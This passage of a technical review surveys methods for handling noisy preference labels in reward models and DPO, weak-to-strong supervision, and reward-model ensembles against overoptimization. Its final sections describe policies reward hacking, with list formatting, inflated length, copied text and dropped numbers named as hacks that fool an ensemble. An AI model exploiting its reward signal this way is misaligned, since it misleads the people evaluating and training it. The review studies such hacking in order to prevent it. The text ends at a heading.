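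Their main experiment used about 155,000 human preferences for training and 6,796 pairs from science, mathematics and coding as the target. On held-out pairs from the target domain, soft weights gave a loss of 0.578, about 15% below ordinary training. The best method that dropped pairs outright reached 0.619. When these methods dropped most of the data, the pairs they kept tended towards longer responses, which may have taught the reward model to use length as a shortcut. This is the selection bias described earlier, though these masks were based on each pair's estimated effect on the target loss, not on uncertainty.

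Soft weights also made doubtful sources useful. Without weights, a reward model trained on 45,000 human-labelled pairs and 110,000 AI-labelled pairs was no better than one trained on the human-labelled pairs alone. With learned weights, the model trained on the mixture was better than one trained on either source. Weights learned on a model with 0.5 billion parameters also improved models with up to 7 billion. These results depend on the target set, because the weights measure how useful a pair is for that set, not whether its label is correct.

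Masking worked well in experiments by Pan and colleagues. Their method, SelectiveRM, matches each recorded label with the reward model's predictions for responses that have similar embeddings. It has to match only a set fraction of the data, so it leaves out the labels that fit their neighbours worst. The best fraction was roughly one minus the noise rate. On PKU-SafeRLHF with artificially flipped labels, squared error fell from 0.089 with ordinary training to 0.057, compared with 0.083 for forward correction and 0.082 for Co-teaching. Policies trained against the resulting reward model also scored higher on three safety benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-7B, the gains were between 0.018 and 0.051 on a scale from zero to one.

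That experiment favours masking because every label it flipped became an error. A correct label on an unusual response can also contradict its neighbours, so a mask could wrongly drop it. Pan and colleagues acknowledge the opposite failure, in which systematic errors agree with one another and so look consistent.

Random disagreement may not need removing if there is enough data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 labels at random from Bradley-Terry probabilities, and 33.6% differed from the noiseless answer. Performance still improved with scale in the same way, though the paper suggests that averaging out the noise may take more comparisons.

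### What each treatment does to one pair

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In place of the difference between two reward scores, it uses

m = β [log(π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x))]

where y⁺ is the response labelled better and y⁻ the other. The loss is −log σ(m), the same as for a reward model with m in place of Δ, so the arithmetic below applies to both.

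Two common variants assume that each label is flipped with probability ε. Conservative DPO (cDPO) smooths the label by adding (1 − ε) times the loss on the recorded preference to ε times the loss on the reversed preference. Robust DPO (rDPO), as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, applies the loss correction from earlier. The table shows how strongly one pair pushes m up when ε = 0.2, where a negative number means the pair pushes m down.

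| Treatment | Push on m | Model contradicts the label (m = −3) | Model is undecided (m = 0) | Model agrees with the label (m = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 1 − σ(m) | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Half weight | 0.5 × (1 − σ(m)) | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Smoothing (cDPO) | 0.8 − σ(m) | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.15 |
| Correction (rDPO) | 1.33 − σ(m) | 1.29 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Mask | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flip | −σ(m) | −0.05 | −0.50 | −0.95 |

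At first, smoothing does little to stop a wrong label from pushing the model in the wrong direction. Its main effect comes later, when it keeps the model from becoming more than 80% sure of any pair. Under correction, the push never falls below 0.33. A policy that can fit each pair separately can therefore keep lowering the loss by increasing m, even on pairs with wrong labels.

Both variants treat every pair the same way. *CleanRM* (2026) instead estimates a flip rate for each example, using a few clean labels. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) learns a weight for each pair without clean labels, by checking whether preferences stay consistent when the prompt changes. Filtered DPO applies a mask, dropping pairs where a pretrained reward model doesn't score the preferred response far enough above the other.

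### Flipping, neutralising or masking

*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) combines several of these treatments. During training, it compares m for each pair with m's running average. A high m counts as evidence that the label is right, a very low m as evidence that it is reversed, and an m near the average as evidence that the pair is a tie. The method gives these three possibilities weights that sum to one, then uses the weights to combine the ordinary loss, the flipped loss and a loss that pulls m towards zero. Training starts with ordinary DPO because m is not very informative at first.

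Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, PLC-DPO's responses beat those of ordinary DPO 60.5% of the time on average. The next best method, rDPO, averaged 55.5%. ROPO, which combines a noise-aware loss with repeated filtering, averaged 59.6% after training on UltraFeedback but 46.7% across all 57 combinations, with a low of 12.7%. A reward model judged most of these comparisons. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged 200 prompts instead, PLC-DPO's lead over ROPO on one benchmark shrank to 56.75% against 56.5%.

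Cho and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The full method won 59.0% of comparisons with DPO, averaged over four benchmarks. Just down-weighting doubtful pairs gave 53.4%. Removing the treatment of ties from the full method lowered its win rate only to 57.6%, while removing flips lowered it to 51.6%. This fits the earlier finding that reversed labels contain much more information than ties.

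Flipping labels is also riskier than masking them, because it helps only if more than half of the flipped labels are wrong. PLC-DPO's evidence that a label is wrong comes from the policy being trained. With 20% of labels reversed, its flip weight ranked reversed pairs above others with an AUROC of 0.73. Cho and colleagues note that this evidence may fail where the policy and its reference model share systematic errors.

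Caution can also lower performance when the labels are good. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) tested policies that write reward functions for scheduling health workers. At the highest noise level, the most cautious version scored 499, compared with 400 for ordinary DPO, but with no added noise it scored 781, compared with 877 for ordinary DPO.

### Sending uncertain examples back for labelling

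If uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, collecting a new label may help more than masking the example. *Uncertainty and Influence Aware Reward Model Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes UGDA, a method that collects labels for responses the policy produces during training. An ensemble of reward models scores the responses, and UGDA keeps the half on which the models disagree most. From those, it keeps the half whose gradients would most improve the policy on validation examples. GPT-4 rates the remaining quarter from 1 to 5, and the reward models train on these ratings before a new round of policy training.

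A larger reward model then scored the policies. With 2-billion-parameter reward models, UGDA's policy averaged 0.83 on helpfulness prompts. Retraining the reward models on a random quarter of the responses, also rated by GPT-4, gave 0.69. When Sun and colleagues reversed 20% of the original preference labels, the scores fell to 0.75 and 0.57, respectively.

Gleave and Irving found in 2022 that choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement was no better than choosing them at random. UGDA did better, possibly because, unlike their method, it labels the policy's own responses and also selects for influence on the policy. Removing either selection step made the results worse. Masking out high-uncertainty data would have discarded the responses that UGDA sends for labelling.

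### When annotators want different things

None of these treatments is designed for pairs where honest annotators prefer different answers. Suppose 100 people compare a blunt answer, A, with a gentle one, B, and 70 prefer A. The table shows what a reward model would learn from this question alone.

| Treatment | Learned probability that A is preferred | Score of A minus score of B |
|---|---|---|
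| Keep all 100 labels, at any equal weight | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Smooth with ε = 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Correct for ε = 0.2 | 0.83 | 1.61 |
| Give the minority's labels half weight | 0.82 | 1.54 |
| Mask or flip the minority's labels | Approaches 1 | Grows without limit |
| Treat the pair as a tie | 0.50 | 0 |
| Mask the whole question | Depends on other questions | Depends on other questions |

When people disagree about a question, only weighting their labels equally preserves the split in their preferences. Loss correction exaggerates the majority's share because it treats some of the minority's labels as mistakes. Masking the whole question avoids favoring either side, but the reward model then has to extrapolate from questions on which people agree.

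The experiments with preference strength cannot distinguish incorrect labels from the preferences of a minority. If a minority consistently wanted something different, reward models trained mostly on the majority's labels would give the minority's pairs negative strengths. Training on those pairs alone would give below-chance accuracy on a validation set dominated by the majority, and flipping their labels would raise that accuracy. Wang and colleagues attribute these same results to incorrect labels.

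Current methods also detect contested pairs only weakly. Cho and colleagues applied PLC-DPO to MultiPref, a dataset with several annotators per pair. The average weight on "tie" was 0.081 where the annotators were unanimous, 0.090 where they disagreed and 0.100 where most of them judged the pair a tie.

Ordinary reward modelling estimates the share of people who prefer each response, provided that training does not alter the labels. But a score difference of 0.85 could mean that everybody slightly prefers A, or that two groups have strong and opposite preferences. Some reward models, such as URM from 2024, which Zhang and colleagues describe, try to address this by predicting a distribution of scores. Developers still cannot distinguish the two situations from one label per pair, so they also need repeated labels or a record of who gave each one.

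One objection is that a single policy must still choose an answer. Under a KL penalty, the best policy gives each response with probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β). If the reference model is equally likely to give A or B, the policy gives A 70% of the time at β = 1. At β = 0.1 it gives B about once in 4,800 times, and without a penalty it never gives B. An accurate record of the disagreement therefore does little for the minority who prefer B when A and B are the only options.

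The minority's labels can still change the outcome when there is a third option. Suppose response C asks the user which style they want, and all 30 people in the minority and 25 of the majority prefer it to A. With every label kept, C beats A 55 to 45. If a mask removes the minority's labels, A wins 45 to 25, and the policy learns to give the blunt answer without asking.

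## Can a strong model learn from only the labels its weak supervisor is likely to have right?

People cannot reliably judge everything that a capable model produces, such as a million lines of complicated code. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) proposed studying this problem by replacing the human supervisor with a model weaker than the one being trained. A weak model makes many of its mistakes on hard questions, so a filter that removes its doubtful labels also tends to remove the questions from which the stronger model could learn most.

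### How the experiment works

A small pretrained model trains on true labels and becomes the supervisor, or teacher. It then labels new examples, and a larger model, the student, trains on those labels. A second copy of the larger model trains on true labels to show what the student could have achieved. The usual measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

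If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the copy trained on true labels 80%, the student has recovered 15 of the 20 points, or 75% of the gap. A student that matches its supervisor recovers 0%. The figure is negative if the student does worse than its supervisor, and above 100% if it beats the copy trained on true labels.

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family. Students almost always did better than their supervisors, and on 22 language tasks the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On the preference data behind ChatGPT's reward models, they usually recovered only about 10%.

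A strong student can outperform its weak supervisor because pretraining has already given it a good representation of the task, which the weak labels only have to elicit. But a student that perfectly fitted unlimited weak labels would copy every error and do no better than its supervisor. On the language tasks, stopping training when the student did best on true labels would have recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap between the supervisor and a strong model trained on true labels than training to the end.

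Burns and colleagues warn that the experiment may be easier than the real problem. Human errors may be easier for a future model to imitate than small models' errors are for today's students. The students' pretraining data also included human-level work on these tasks, but comparable examples may not exist for superhuman tasks.

### Giving weight to the student's own answers

To reduce copying, Burns and colleagues added a term to the loss that strengthens the student's confidence in its own answers, even where they contradict the weak label. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) writes this auxiliary confidence loss as

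L = (1 − γ) × CE(f, y_w) + γ × CE(f, f̂)

where CE is cross-entropy, f is the student's prediction, y_w is the weak label, and f̂ is the student's prediction rounded to a definite answer. The weight γ rises from zero during training, so the student learns the task from the weak labels before its own answers count.

Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 and the student gives it 0.9. Ordinary training pulls the student towards 0.2. At γ = 0.5, the two terms act like a single label of 0.6, so the student keeps answering "yes". But a student at 0.55 would also move towards 0.6, because its prediction is rounded to 1 however narrowly it favours "yes".

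With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median share of the performance gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It slightly lowered the performance of smaller students.

A later test by EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, was less conclusive. It used a Qwen1.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise a Llama 3 model with 8 billion. The confidence loss beat ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). EleutherAI points out that its models fall in the size range where Burns and colleagues also saw little effect.

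Relying on the student's own answers can also make it learn less of what the supervisor is supposed to teach. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) tested a stand-in for the confidence loss, in which the student trained on both the supervisor's answer and its own answer to each question. Accuracy rose, but the student picked up less of the supervisor's style. That would matter if the supervisor were meant to teach a preference rather than a fact.

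In *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) changed how strongly each weak label affects the student by replacing the usual loss with reverse KL divergence. This measures the mismatch between the student's and teacher's predictions, averaged over the student's probabilities instead of the teacher's. When the student predicts 0.6, the cross-entropy gradient is 2.8 times as large for a confident label of 0.05 as for a doubtful one of 0.4. With reverse KL, it is 4.1 times as large. Reverse KL did better than ordinary KL in all 12 comparisons between GPT-2 models on preference data, but Yao and colleagues caution that it may amplify extreme noise, which would include confident mistakes.

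Preference data remain difficult. In a 2026 experiment at Anthropic, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters supervised one with 4 billion on chat preferences. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. According to the news site Claw Times, one of these methods was to train only on confident weak labels. Claude agents working on the same problem then reached 97%, but The Decoder reports that the gains disappeared on a production model.

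### Keeping the answers that the teacher repeats

Filtering has worked better in mathematics. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, used a filter based on the teacher's consistency, followed by a second stage that recovers some of the discarded questions:

1. The teacher writes ten step-by-step solutions to each question. Its most common answer becomes the label, and the share of solutions that reach it becomes the confidence.
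2. The student trains on the questions whose confidence meets a threshold.
3. The trained student answers the discarded questions, and a second threshold keeps those on which its answers agree.
4. A fresh copy of the original strong model trains on both sets of questions.

Agreement among sampled answers is probably a better sign of correctness for mathematics problems than for yes-or-no verdicts, because a mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers. In Shi and colleagues' data, labels became more accurate as the threshold rose.

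The experiments used two pairs of models and two datasets: GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and MATH, which is harder. The table shows accuracy, with the recovered gap in brackets.

| Teacher → student | Test | Teacher | Student, all weak labels | Student, first stage | Student, second stage | Student, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B → 70B | GSM8K | 74.8% | 75.2% (7%) | 80.3% (99%) | 81.5% (121%) | 80.4% |
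| Llama 3, 8B → 70B | MATH | 23.8% | 27.2% (36%) | 34.4% (113%) | 35.2% (121%) | 33.2% |
| DeepSeek, 7B → 67B | GSM8K | 48.4% | 62.4% (51%) | 71.1% (83%) | 72.9% (90%) | 75.7% |
| DeepSeek, 7B → 67B | MATH | 11.4% | 16.8% (66%) | 21.2% (120%) | 21.8% (127%) | 19.6% |

The first stage accounts for most of the improvement. On a 500-question MATH test, the second stage's gains are only four and three more correct answers, too few to be sure of. The evidence for the second stage is stronger on a larger MATH test, where the DeepSeek student scored 20.0% after the first stage and 21.3% after the second, with both thresholds at 30%. All the figures in the table are also the best of several thresholds, which biases the filtered results upward.

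Relabelling helped only when combined with the second filter. When Shi and colleagues added back all the discarded GSM8K questions with the Llama student's answers, accuracy fell at three of four first-stage thresholds and stayed the same at the fourth. EleutherAI likewise found no consistent gain when a trained student relabelled its entire training set and a fresh copy trained on the new labels.

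### What a strict filter removes

As the threshold rose, the average difficulty of the remaining MATH questions fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a scale from 1 to 5. Counting and probability shrank from 10.79% of the data to 4.31%. The labels were cleaner, but the students eventually got worse:

| Required agreement | Llama 3, GSM8K | Llama 3, MATH | DeepSeek, GSM8K | DeepSeek, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
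| No filter | 75.2% | 27.2% | 62.4% | 16.8% |
| 30% | 79.4% | 27.2% | 68.7% | 21.2% |
| 50% | 79.0% | 30.0% | 69.7% | 17.6% |
| 70% | 80.3% | 34.4% | 71.1% | 16.4% |
| 90% | 80.1% | 32.6% | 68.4% | 12.0% |
| 100% | 78.2% | 22.6% | 67.6% | Not reported |

On MATH, the best threshold for the Llama pair was 70%. At that threshold, the DeepSeek student did slightly worse than with no filter, probably because its teacher, which solves only 11% of the test, seldom gives the same answer seven times out of ten. When Shi and colleagues required all ten answers to agree, the Llama student did worse on MATH than its teacher.

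### Trust functions

Comparing a teacher's repeated answers cannot reveal an error that it makes every time. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) instead trained a small network to predict whether the teacher's label is right from the teacher's embedding at the final token of the answer, which the teacher computes anyway. For training data, they ran the teacher on a related dataset with known answers and marked each response right or wrong. The network then scored the teacher's labels on the target questions, and the student trained only on the highest-scoring labels.

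They compared this with other ways of choosing the same number of examples. For multiple-choice questions, that number was the number of labels the teacher had right, up to 2,000. They used the true answers to set this number but not to choose the examples. For chess, every method used 50,000 puzzles. The table shows the students' accuracy. AIME is a set of hard mathematics competition problems.

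| How the training examples were chosen | Multiple choice, OLMo2 1B → 13B | Multiple choice, Qwen3 0.6B → 14B | AIME, Qwen3 1.7B → 4B | Chess, Qwen3 0.6B → 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 73.8% | 79.4% | 10.9% | 0% |
| Random | 74.7% | 86.0% | 19.6% | 38.1% |
| Teacher's token probabilities | 75.1% | 85.7% | 20.7% | 37.5% |
| Token probabilities after five worked examples | 77.9% | 86.5% | – | – |
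| Agreement of two teachers | 76.7% | 85.1% | – | – |
| Reward model | 78.4% | 86.1% | 23.3% | – |
| Trust function | 80.9% | 87.1% | 22.0% | 44.1% |
| True labels | 81.2% | 87.0% | 22.9% | 39.9% |

Training with the trust function came close to or beat training on true labels in all four columns. On AIME, a specialised reward model with 72 billion parameters did even better, but it is far larger than the teacher or the student.

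Random selection also did surprisingly well on AIME, and other researchers have found that Qwen models can improve at mathematics even when the rewards are spurious. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore tested a Gemma teacher with a Llama student, which should be less prone to such gains. On MATH, training on randomly selected weak labels lowered the student's accuracy from 45.8% to 43.0%, while training on those selected by the trust function raised it to 51.1%, close to the 51.7% from true labels.

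Burns and colleagues' formula for the recovered gap would have hidden much of the difference between methods. Before any training, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo2 student was far better than its teacher, which scored 43.1%. By that formula, the untrained student scores 81%, compared with 83% with random selection and 99% with the trust function. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure progress from the untrained student, which gives 12% for random selection and 96% for the trust function.

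The multiple-choice averages also depend heavily on one benchmark. About four fifths of the trust function's lead over random selection for that OLMo2 student came from OpenBookQA, where the network separated right from wrong labels perfectly (AUROC 1.00). It did almost as well on the two ARC benchmarks. Overlap in the data may explain these results, because the network learned from the training questions of the MMLU benchmark, and the large training set distributed with MMLU includes questions from ARC and OpenBookQA.

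The other two benchmarks, SciQ and SocialIQA, are probably a fairer test. The AUROC there was between 0.69 and 0.85. On average over all eight students, the trust function beat random selection by 1.3 percentage points, but it beat token probabilities after five worked examples by only 0.2 points.

A trust function needs labelled data from a related source. In chess, its AUROC was 0.76 with 100 labelled examples, 0.84 with 1,000 and 0.96 with 50,000. The task format must also stay the same. A network trained on chess and applied to multiple-choice questions had an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than chance. Because the method uses the teacher's activations, it cannot be applied directly to a human supervisor.

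In chess, the trust function gave high scores to some of the teacher's moves that differed from the puzzle's official solution. The chess engine Stockfish often rated these moves higher than the official solution, so some apparent errors were not errors. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also reused each trained student as the teacher of a larger one. The final 14-billion-parameter student reached 48.2%, compared with 44.1% when it learned directly from the smallest teacher.

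### When does a tilt towards easy examples help?

Trust functions also select easy questions more often than hard ones. From a pool of 2,749 competition problems, the network kept 416 answers from the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen teacher. Problems with a difficulty rating below 3 made up 25% of the pool but 83% of the selection. Uzunoğlu and colleagues suggest that selecting mostly easy problems can help by acting as an easy-first curriculum, whereas Shi and colleagues attribute the harm from strict filters to the loss of hard questions.

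One difference is the amount of data. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, a stricter threshold left easier questions but also fewer of them, so either change could explain the drop in accuracy. Uzunoğlu and colleagues held the number of chess puzzles fixed and tested difficulty separately, by drawing random puzzles with the same mix of difficulty ratings as the trust function's selection:

| Student | Random puzzles, weak labels | Easier random puzzles, weak labels | Trust function's puzzles, weak labels | Random puzzles, true labels | Trust function's puzzles, true labels |
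|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 22.1% | 24.8% | 25.4% | 23.0% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.0% | 29.7% | 35.4% | 36.3% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 33.7% | 32.7% | 38.0% | 37.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 38.1% | 35.9% | 44.1% | 39.9% | 43.6% |

Training on easier puzzles helped the two smaller students. It hurt the two larger ones, even though the teacher is probably right more often on easy puzzles, which should have favoured the easier sample. The harm to the larger students fits Shi and colleagues' results, because their students were also large, with about 70 billion parameters.

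The last two columns compare the two sets of puzzles when every label is correct. The puzzles selected by the trust function gave better results for the smallest and largest students but slightly worse results for the other two. For those two, the trust function's advantage over random weak labels therefore came from more correct labels, not from better puzzles.

The two filters also differ in strictness. If the budget equals the number of correct labels, a trust function that ranks well keeps most of them. Requiring ten identical answers discards a correct label even if the teacher reached it nine times. Filtering in the test with the Llama student was much stricter, keeping 500 of about 7,500 MATH problems, and still raised accuracy. But every method in that test used 500 examples, so it doesn't show whether a looser filter would have done better.

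A developer with some labelled target data can choose a cut-off by limiting the error rate among the labels it selects. Uzunoğlu and colleagues used 3,000 chess puzzles with known answers to find the loosest cut-off whose error rate was probably below 10%. For n selected puzzles, they added a safety margin of √(ln 10 / 2n) to the observed error rate. The chosen cut-off selected about 474 puzzles, so the margin was 4.9 percentage points. It kept 16% of a separate pool, where the error rate also stayed below 10%. This rule limits wrong labels but doesn't prevent hard questions from being dropped.

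How much losing hard problems matters depends on the test. On GSM8K, both of Shi and colleagues' student models did better with even the strictest agreement filter than with no filter, presumably because easy training questions are good preparation for an easy test. On MATH, the Llama student trained with the same filter scored below its teacher. On AIME, a hard test, training on the mostly easy problems chosen by the trust function beat training on a random sample. But the random sample also favoured difficulty levels at which the teacher was accurate, so the comparison is weak evidence about how much losing hard problems hurts.

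Theory gives some support for a moderate filter. *Hard Way, The Only Way* (2026) analyses a linear classifier with far fewer training examples than input dimensions, and finds that the classifier does best when trained on an intermediate share of the examples, starting from the easiest. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) argues more generally that the best choice and weighting of supervisors depend on the student as well as on the supervisors' errors.

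When labels are reliable, hard examples can be much more valuable than easy ones. *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026) compared training a translation model on easy and hard text, using equal amounts that had passed the same quality checks. The model translated 78.7% of specialist terms correctly after training on only easy examples and 89.9% after only hard ones. Training on a mixture with one quarter hard examples produced 71% of that gain. If weak-to-strong training behaves similarly, a second stage like Shi and colleagues' could be worthwhile even when it recovers only a minority of the hard questions, as long as the new labels are mostly right.

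## Does penalising disagreement among reward models stop reward hacking?

Unlike the student in weak-to-strong training, which learns from a fixed set of labels, a policy trained against a reward model keeps producing new responses, and training shifts it towards those the reward model overrates. A common defence is to train several reward models and lower the reward of any response on which they disagree. In most experiments this has reduced or delayed reward hacking, but it does little about errors that all the reward models share.

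### The gold-reward test bed

To detect overoptimization, researchers need to know how good the policy's responses are, and asking people throughout training is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's comparisons of 100,000 pairs of responses. They then trained a policy against a proxy and scored the same responses with the gold model to check whether they were improving.

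The proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Gao and colleagues fitted simple curves to the gold score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original one, then

best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b·log d)

where a and b depend on the proxy's size and training data. In best-of-n selection, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1 when n is about 150 and has fallen to 0.75 by n = 22,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed it in an experiment that went up to n = 60,000.

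Larger proxy reward models and more preference data both raised the gold score. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the original policy, so it had the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that the KL result may be sensitive to the training settings.

Ordinary random noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall in gold score. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the gold score. Each extra point of proxy score then brings half a point of gold score on average, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score but does not fall. A fall requires something else, such as noise with occasional extreme values or errors that grow as the policy moves away from the training data. Averaging several reward models reduces independent noise, but it reduces these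 other errors only if the models make them on different responses.

### Three ways to combine reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to turn the scores r₁, …, r_K of an ensemble into one reward:

| Rule | Reward |
|---|---|
| Mean | (r₁ + … + r_K) / K |
| Worst-case | The lowest of r₁, …, r_K |
| Uncertainty-weighted | Mean − λ × variance |

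Despite its name, the uncertainty-weighted rule is a form of pessimism, and λ sets its strength.

The mean is not pessimistic, so one member that greatly overrates a response can still raise its reward. The worst-case rule prevents this if at least one member does not overrate the response. But it also lowers rewards when the members are merely noisy. If five members are right on average and make independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest score is on average 1.16 below the truth. With ten members it is 1.54 below, so a larger ensemble makes the rule more pessimistic even if its members are just as accurate.

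### One formula for all three

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that the three rules are limits or approximations of a single formula. Let p be the distribution of possible rewards for a response, such as equal weight on each member's score. An imaginary adversary replaces p with another distribution Q to make the average reward low, but pays a cost for moving away from p. The adversary minimises

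E_Q[r] + β KL(Q‖p)

where E_Q is the average under Q and β is the price of each unit of KL divergence. To find the minimum, let Z = E_p[e^(−r/β)] and define Q\* as the distribution proportional to p(r)e^(−r/β), which shifts weight towards low rewards. Substituting Q\* turns the adversary's total into

β KL(Q‖Q\*) − β log Z

KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when Q = Q\*, so the lowest possible total is

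r̃ = −β log E_p[e^(−r/β)]

When β is very large, the adversary can't afford to move and r̃ is the mean. As β approaches zero, moving is free and r̃ becomes the lowest score. If p is a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then E_p[e^(−r/β)] = e^(−μ/β + σ²/2β²), which gives

r̃ = μ − σ²/2β

This is the uncertainty-weighted rule with λ = 1/2β.

The scores from a real ensemble may not be Gaussian. For example, if eight of ten members score a response 2 and the other two score it −1, the mean is 1.4, the minimum is −1 and the variance is 1.44.

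| β | Adversary's weight on the two low scores | Exact r̃ | Variance rule, μ − σ²/2β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 1.32 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 83% | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| 0.25 | More than 99.9% | −0.60 | −1.48 |

At β = 1, the variance rule is less pessimistic than the exact formula. At β = 0.25, it gives a lower reward than any member did, and no weighted average of the members' rewards could be that low. In this example, that happens whenever β is below 0.3.

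Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule as the default for small ensembles, because a single low score can dominate the exact formula when β is small. The variance is also hard to estimate from a few members. With five members, the typical error is about 71% of the variance.

The formula doesn't determine how pessimistic to be. For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues set β equal to the coefficient of the policy's KL penalty, although they say the two need not match. Coste and colleagues used λ = 0.1 in one run with a KL coefficient of 0.01, but matching β to that coefficient would have implied λ = 50. Without a KL penalty, matching would mean always using the lowest score.

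Uncertainty alone does not justify pessimism either. Without an adversary, a Bayesian derivation in the same paper gives β log E_p[e^(r/β)], which is never below the mean. For the ten members above, it is 1.79 at β = 1. The case for lowering the reward depends on the claim that optimization will exploit whatever the reward model overrates. The paper has no experiments testing how well any of the rules prevents this.

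### Evidence from a gold reward model

Coste and colleagues tested the rules in a version of Gao and colleagues' test bed, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. The five proxies in each ensemble shared a pretrained model and training data but differed in the order of the data and the random starting values of the final layer. In half of the experiments, Coste and colleagues reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

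In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 candidates, ensembles of proxies with 44 million parameters improved the final gold score over a single proxy by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules showed no overoptimization with either kind of label, while the mean overoptimized with noisy labels.

Overoptimization was harder to eliminate in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the two pessimistic rules only reduced it. Adding a penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of performance. With a single proxy reward model, eliminating it took a penalty of 0.2, which lowered the final gold score considerably.

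Pessimism seems to have helped because the penalty kept the policy among responses on which the members agreed. With noisy labels, the variance of the members' scores grew during training to about 2.5 times its starting value when the policy maximised the mean, but to only about 1.2 times under the uncertainty-weighted rule. The results changed little with λ over a reasonable range, and adding a fifth member to four helped little. The pessimistic rules also helped when the proxies, at 1.3 billion parameters, were almost as large as the policy.

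### Hacks that an ensemble rewards

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion using human preferences. They compared two kinds of five-member ensemble. In a finetune ensemble, all members start from the same pretrained model and differ only in the random seed used for preference training. In a pretrain ensemble, each member also has its own pretraining run, which takes far more compute but makes the members more diverse.

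When best-of-n selection used the mean score of a pretrain ensemble, its summaries of Reddit posts beat the original policy's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for a finetune ensemble and 85.3% for a single reward model. Each reward model had 3 billion parameters. The rule for combining scores mattered less than the diversity of the ensemble's members. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean helped slightly, but only with the smaller reward models on summarisation, and the worst-case rule was generally inferior.

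In reinforcement learning, the policies' training reward sometimes rose while their scores from a larger reward model, used as a judge, fell. This happened most often with single reward models, in many cases with finetune ensembles, and with pretrain ensembles only when their members were the smallest size. A language model not trained on the preference data detected more reward hacking than the judge did, which suggests that the judge shared some of the errors of the reward models used in training.

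Eisenstein and colleagues then examined the policies' outputs and found several hacks that survived in a pretrain ensemble:

| Task | What changed during training against the ensemble |
|---|---|
| Helpful dialogue | Answers in list format rose from about 8% to about 50% |
| Reddit summaries | Length doubled, and so did the longest passage copied from the post |
| Factual news summaries | Summaries became shorter and left out more numbers |

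Lists were equally common, at about 8%, in the preferred and rejected answers, so the reward models had not picked up a simple difference in how often the two groups used them. People slightly preferred longer summaries, but policy training exaggerated that preference far beyond anything in the data.

Eisenstein and colleagues think that disagreement within an ensemble reflects uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad responses but understates it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Suppose five reward models overrate list-formatted answers by 0.9, 0.95, 1, 1.05 and 1.1 points. The variance is 0.005, so a variance penalty with λ = 0.5 removes only 0.0025 points of the 1-point average error.

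These tests of specific hacks used the mean, so they do not show directly how well a penalty on disagreement would have worked. That matters most for lists. When each of the five members trained a policy alone, only three of the policies used lists about half of the time, so the other two members might have disagreed enough for a pessimistic rule to limit the hack. On factual summaries, all five members led to the same behaviour, so a pessimistic rule would have had less disagreement to use.

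### Why the two conclusions differ

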